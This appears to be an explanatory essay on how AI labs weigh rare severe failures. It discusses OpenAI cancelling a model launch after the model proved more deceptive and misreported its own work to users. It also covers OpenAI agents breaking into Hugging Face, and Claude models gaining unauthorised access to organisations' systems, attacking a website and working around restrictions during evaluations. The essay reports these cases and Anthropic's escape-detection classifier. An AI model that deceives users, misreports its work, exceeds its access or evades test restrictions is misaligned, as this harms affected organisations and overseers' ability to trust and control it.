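Outsiders can't judge how close the decision was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. The press accounts give no failure rates, thresholds or numbers of test runs, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short or whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

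The episode also shows that one kind of improvement is weak evidence of another. OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained with new techniques, resisted hostile users' attempts to get round its safeguards much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, including over long tasks. The next version still misreported its own work to ordinary users.

OpenAI has applied a stricter standard when it worries about what a model could do. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and held back certain larger runs for longer. Because Astra models may have a critical level of ability in cyberattacks, OpenAI also requires its strictest security for all work involving them, and kept many tasks paused until they met that requirement. These restrictions are closer to a worst-case standard because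 they depend on how much harm a failure could do, regardless of the measured failure rate.

Anthropic's decision was of this second kind. In July 2026 it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The models acted as if their surroundings were simulated, but they did real harm. One of them attacked a company's website in four separate runs.

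Anthropic then built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

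Removing the access makes more sense as protection against a rare failure that could be much worse. If the standard had been average harm, the minimal impact would have been a reason to carry on while fixing the problem. The hospital made the same choice when it took away the agent's email, and Anthropic could make it without knowing why Claude had worked around the restrictions.

Anthropic does not appear to have published how often Claude did this per run with live access, how many escape attempts the classifier misses, or what would have to change before it restores access. The 481 million transcripts can't provide the per-run rate, because in many of them the model may have had no route to the internet.

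The suspension also makes measurement harder, because Anthropic now has to test an agent that will browse the live web on a copy of the web, and the agent may recognise that it is a copy.
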